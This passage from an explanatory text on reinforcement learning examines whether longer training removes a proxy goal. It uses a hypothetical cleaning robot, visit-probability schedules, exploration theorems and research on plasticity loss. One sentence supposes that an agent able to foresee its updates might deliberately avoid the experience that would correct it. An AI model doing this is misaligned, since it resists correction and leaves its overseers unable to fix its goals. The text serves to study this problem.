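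One participant in the debate added that regularisation (any extra term that favours some policies over others) can outweigh a small difference in reward. For example, if the better behaviour earned 0.0016 more reward than the proxy, an agent trained with an entropy bonus of weight 0.01 would settle on choosing the better behaviour 54% of the time and the proxy 46%, and further training would not change this.

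### Counting the visits

For proxies that differ from the intended goal only in some situations, the dispute comes down to how often the agent enters those situations over a whole training run. Let p_t be the probability that episode t includes a distinguishing situation, given everything that has happened so far. The expected number of such episodes among the first T is

$$\mathbb{E}[N_T]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\Big]$$

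Suppose the probability p_t that the agent visits the correcting states in episode t, given the earlier episodes, follows a fixed schedule. If the sum of the p_t stays finite however long training lasts, the expected number of visits is finite, so with probability 1 the agent makes only finitely many. If the sum grows without limit, a version of the Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that with probability 1 the visits never stop, even though each episode depends on earlier ones.

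The table compares four schedules for p_t.

| Probability of a visit in episode t | Expected visits in the first million episodes | Expected visits in the second million |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1.6 | 0.0000005 |
| 1/t | 14 | 0.7 |
| 1/√t | 2,000 | 830 |
| 1/1,000 in every episode | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the probability of a visit in episode t is 1/t², the expected total number of visits is π²/6, or about 1.6. After the first thousand episodes, the probability of ever seeing another visit is about 0.001, so longer training will almost certainly not help. If the probability is 1/t, an agent that trained forever would make infinitely many visits. But the expected number grows only logarithmically, so after the first million episodes, an expected ten more visits would take about 22 billion more episodes. A proof that the visits never stop can therefore be correct but of no practical use when training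 time is limited.

The robot's p_t depends on its updates. Suppose it enters the rooms in 1% of shifts at first and ruins a carpet every time it does. Its baseline is 0.6, so a shift in the corridor leaves its policy unchanged, while each ruined carpet lowers the score of the rooms relative to the corridor. With a step size of 0.05, each visit cuts the odds of entering a room by about 15%. The first visit takes about 100 shifts, the next about 117, and later ones take longer still. In a million shifts the robot makes about 47 visits, compared with 10,000 at a constant 1%. Training ten times as long adds only about 14 more. Learning from correct penalties therefore makes p_t follow the 1/t schedule, up to a constant factor.

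Whether this is enough depends on how much practice the robot needs. If it learns to handle carpets after 20 visits, it needs about 14,000 shifts. If it takes 60 visits, it needs 8.5 million shifts, and for 100 visits about 5 billion. Because the number of shifts grows exponentially with the amount of practice, a proxy that disappears in a day on one task can outlast any realistic training run on a task that is only somewhat harder.

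Some algorithms lower p_t so fast that the robot may never go in again, as in the earlier example of sampled natural policy gradient without a baseline. An agent that can foresee how an update would change it might also deliberately avoid the experience that would lead to that update.

### Exploration that never dies out

Textbook proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the agent keeps trying every action, which rules out an agent that avoids the corrective experience. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) covers on-policy methods that keep a table with one value for each action in each state. It proves that such a method reaches the best policy if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, gradually shifts to choosing only the action it rates highest, and reduces the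 size of its learning steps at a suitable rate. Researchers call the first two conditions GLIE, short for "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

The two halves of the condition pull against each other. Exploration has to fade, or the agent would go on making random mistakes for ever, but it must fade slowly enough that the total number of tries has no limit. One schedule that does this is ε-greedy exploration with

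$$\varepsilon(s)=\frac{c}{n(s)}$$

where n(s) is the number of visits to state s so far and c is a constant between 0 and 1. A schedule with n(s)² in the denominator would fade too fast, for the reason in the first row of the table.

Even the slower schedule helps little in practice when the detour is long. If c is close to 1, the robot that needs one turn and four forward moves to get into a room makes the turn at random about 3.6 times in a million passes of the right spot in the corridor. Because it has reached the position after the turn only three or four times, it makes the next unusual move about half a time on average. At each later step, the number of tries grows only with the logarithm of the number of tries at the step before. The theorem still holds, and the robot will enter the room infinitely often if it runs for ever.

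Practical training rarely satisfies the condition that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often while its policy becomes greedy. An agent with a constant ε keeps exploring but never becomes greedy, while a PPO policy may become nearly deterministic long before the agent has tried everything. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks, because an update for one state changes the outputs for others. Exploration also ends when designers stop training. In the physical world, an agent cannot try everything infinitely often because some actions, such as driving down a staircase, could destroy it.

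### Learning less from late experience

A visit late in training may do less to correct the proxy than an early one, although the discussion so far has treated the two as equal. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents can rely so heavily on their earliest experience that they learn little from what comes later. In one experiment, the researchers used SAC to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. They let the agent collect 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on those steps alone, and then trained it normally. It failed to learn the task even after hundreds of thousands of new steps.

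In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates for every step it took learned poorly, but a new network that started with that agent's stored experience did much better, so the data were not the problem. The paper's remedy is therefore to periodically reset the last layers of the network, or the whole network, to random values while keeping the replay buffer. The agent's score drops after each reset but soon recovers, often to a higher level than before.

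Later work supports the finding but explains it differently. *Dissecting Deep Reinforcement Learning with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) traced much of the failure after heavy early training to value estimates that grow out of control. Normalising the network's internal features let agents keep learning without resets. Researchers now usually treat primacy bias as one form of loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new things. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that on-policy agents also lose plasticity when their environment changes. Several remedies from other settings did not work there, and some were worse than doing nothing. Methods that keep refreshing parts of the network during training helped consistently.

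The problem is therefore real, but designers can reduce it, and it differs from the robot's. In Nikishin and colleagues' second experiment, the stored data contained what the agent needed. The robot's buffer contains almost nothing but corridor, so a reset network trained on it would learn to sweep the corridor again. A complete reset could still help, because the robot would drive around mostly at random for a while, as in its first days, and might find a door that its trained policy would have passed. This would work better if the designers also emptied the buffer, although the paper recommends keeping it.

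Loss of plasticity matters most if a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal first appears late in training, for example if the designers add rooms to the training building after a year. A network that has adapted to the corridor for that long may need more examples of carpets than a new network would. The studies measured scores, not goals, so it is unknown how much longer a proxy would last for this reason.

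### Verdicts for the four cases

Longer training does not help if the rooms are locked or the training levels contain nothing that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, because no episode can then include a visit that would distinguish them, whatever the agent does. This is why very long training did not remove the proxies of Langosco and colleagues' coin agents or of the agents that Shah and colleagues trained on short episodes. More training can even strengthen an initial preference for the proxy, as in the analysis by Barzdukas and colleagues.

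Longer training does remove the proxy if the proxy leads the agent straight to the corrective experience, as it did for the tree-harvesting agent. In that case, p_t rises as the agent gets better at pursuing the proxy. The agent must also be able to find the better behaviour, and any damage it does along the way must be reversible.

Longer training could in theory correct a robot that is able to enter the rooms but practically never does, but it fails in practice. At one visit per million shifts, the robot has about a 10% chance of visiting a room at all in 100,000 shifts, and only about a 63% chance in a million. A first visit would probably end with a ruined carpet, which makes a second one less likely. Designers who could train ten times as long would do better to start a tenth of the original shifts inside a room.

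If the agent occasionally enters situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, longer training helps when the designers set how often this happens. In the setting that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analysed, a proxy that loses a full point in 1% of levels falls 0.01 short of the best average return, so further training that cuts the shortfall from 0.01 to 0.001 rules it out. If the frequency depends on the agent's policy, longer training may or may not remove the proxy, because the agent has to master the new situation before it learns to avoid it. Agents can also get worse after a good start, as the PPO agents did in the Frozen T-Maze.

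In this last case, designers can tell which way training is going from the robot's log. They can count how many of its last ten thousand shifts included a room, and how many of those ended with a ruined carpet. If the robot enters rooms as often as before but ruins fewer carpets, more training is likely to help. If its room visits are disappearing faster than it is learning to be careful, more training will mostly produce more shifts spent in the corridor, even though the average reward may still be rising.
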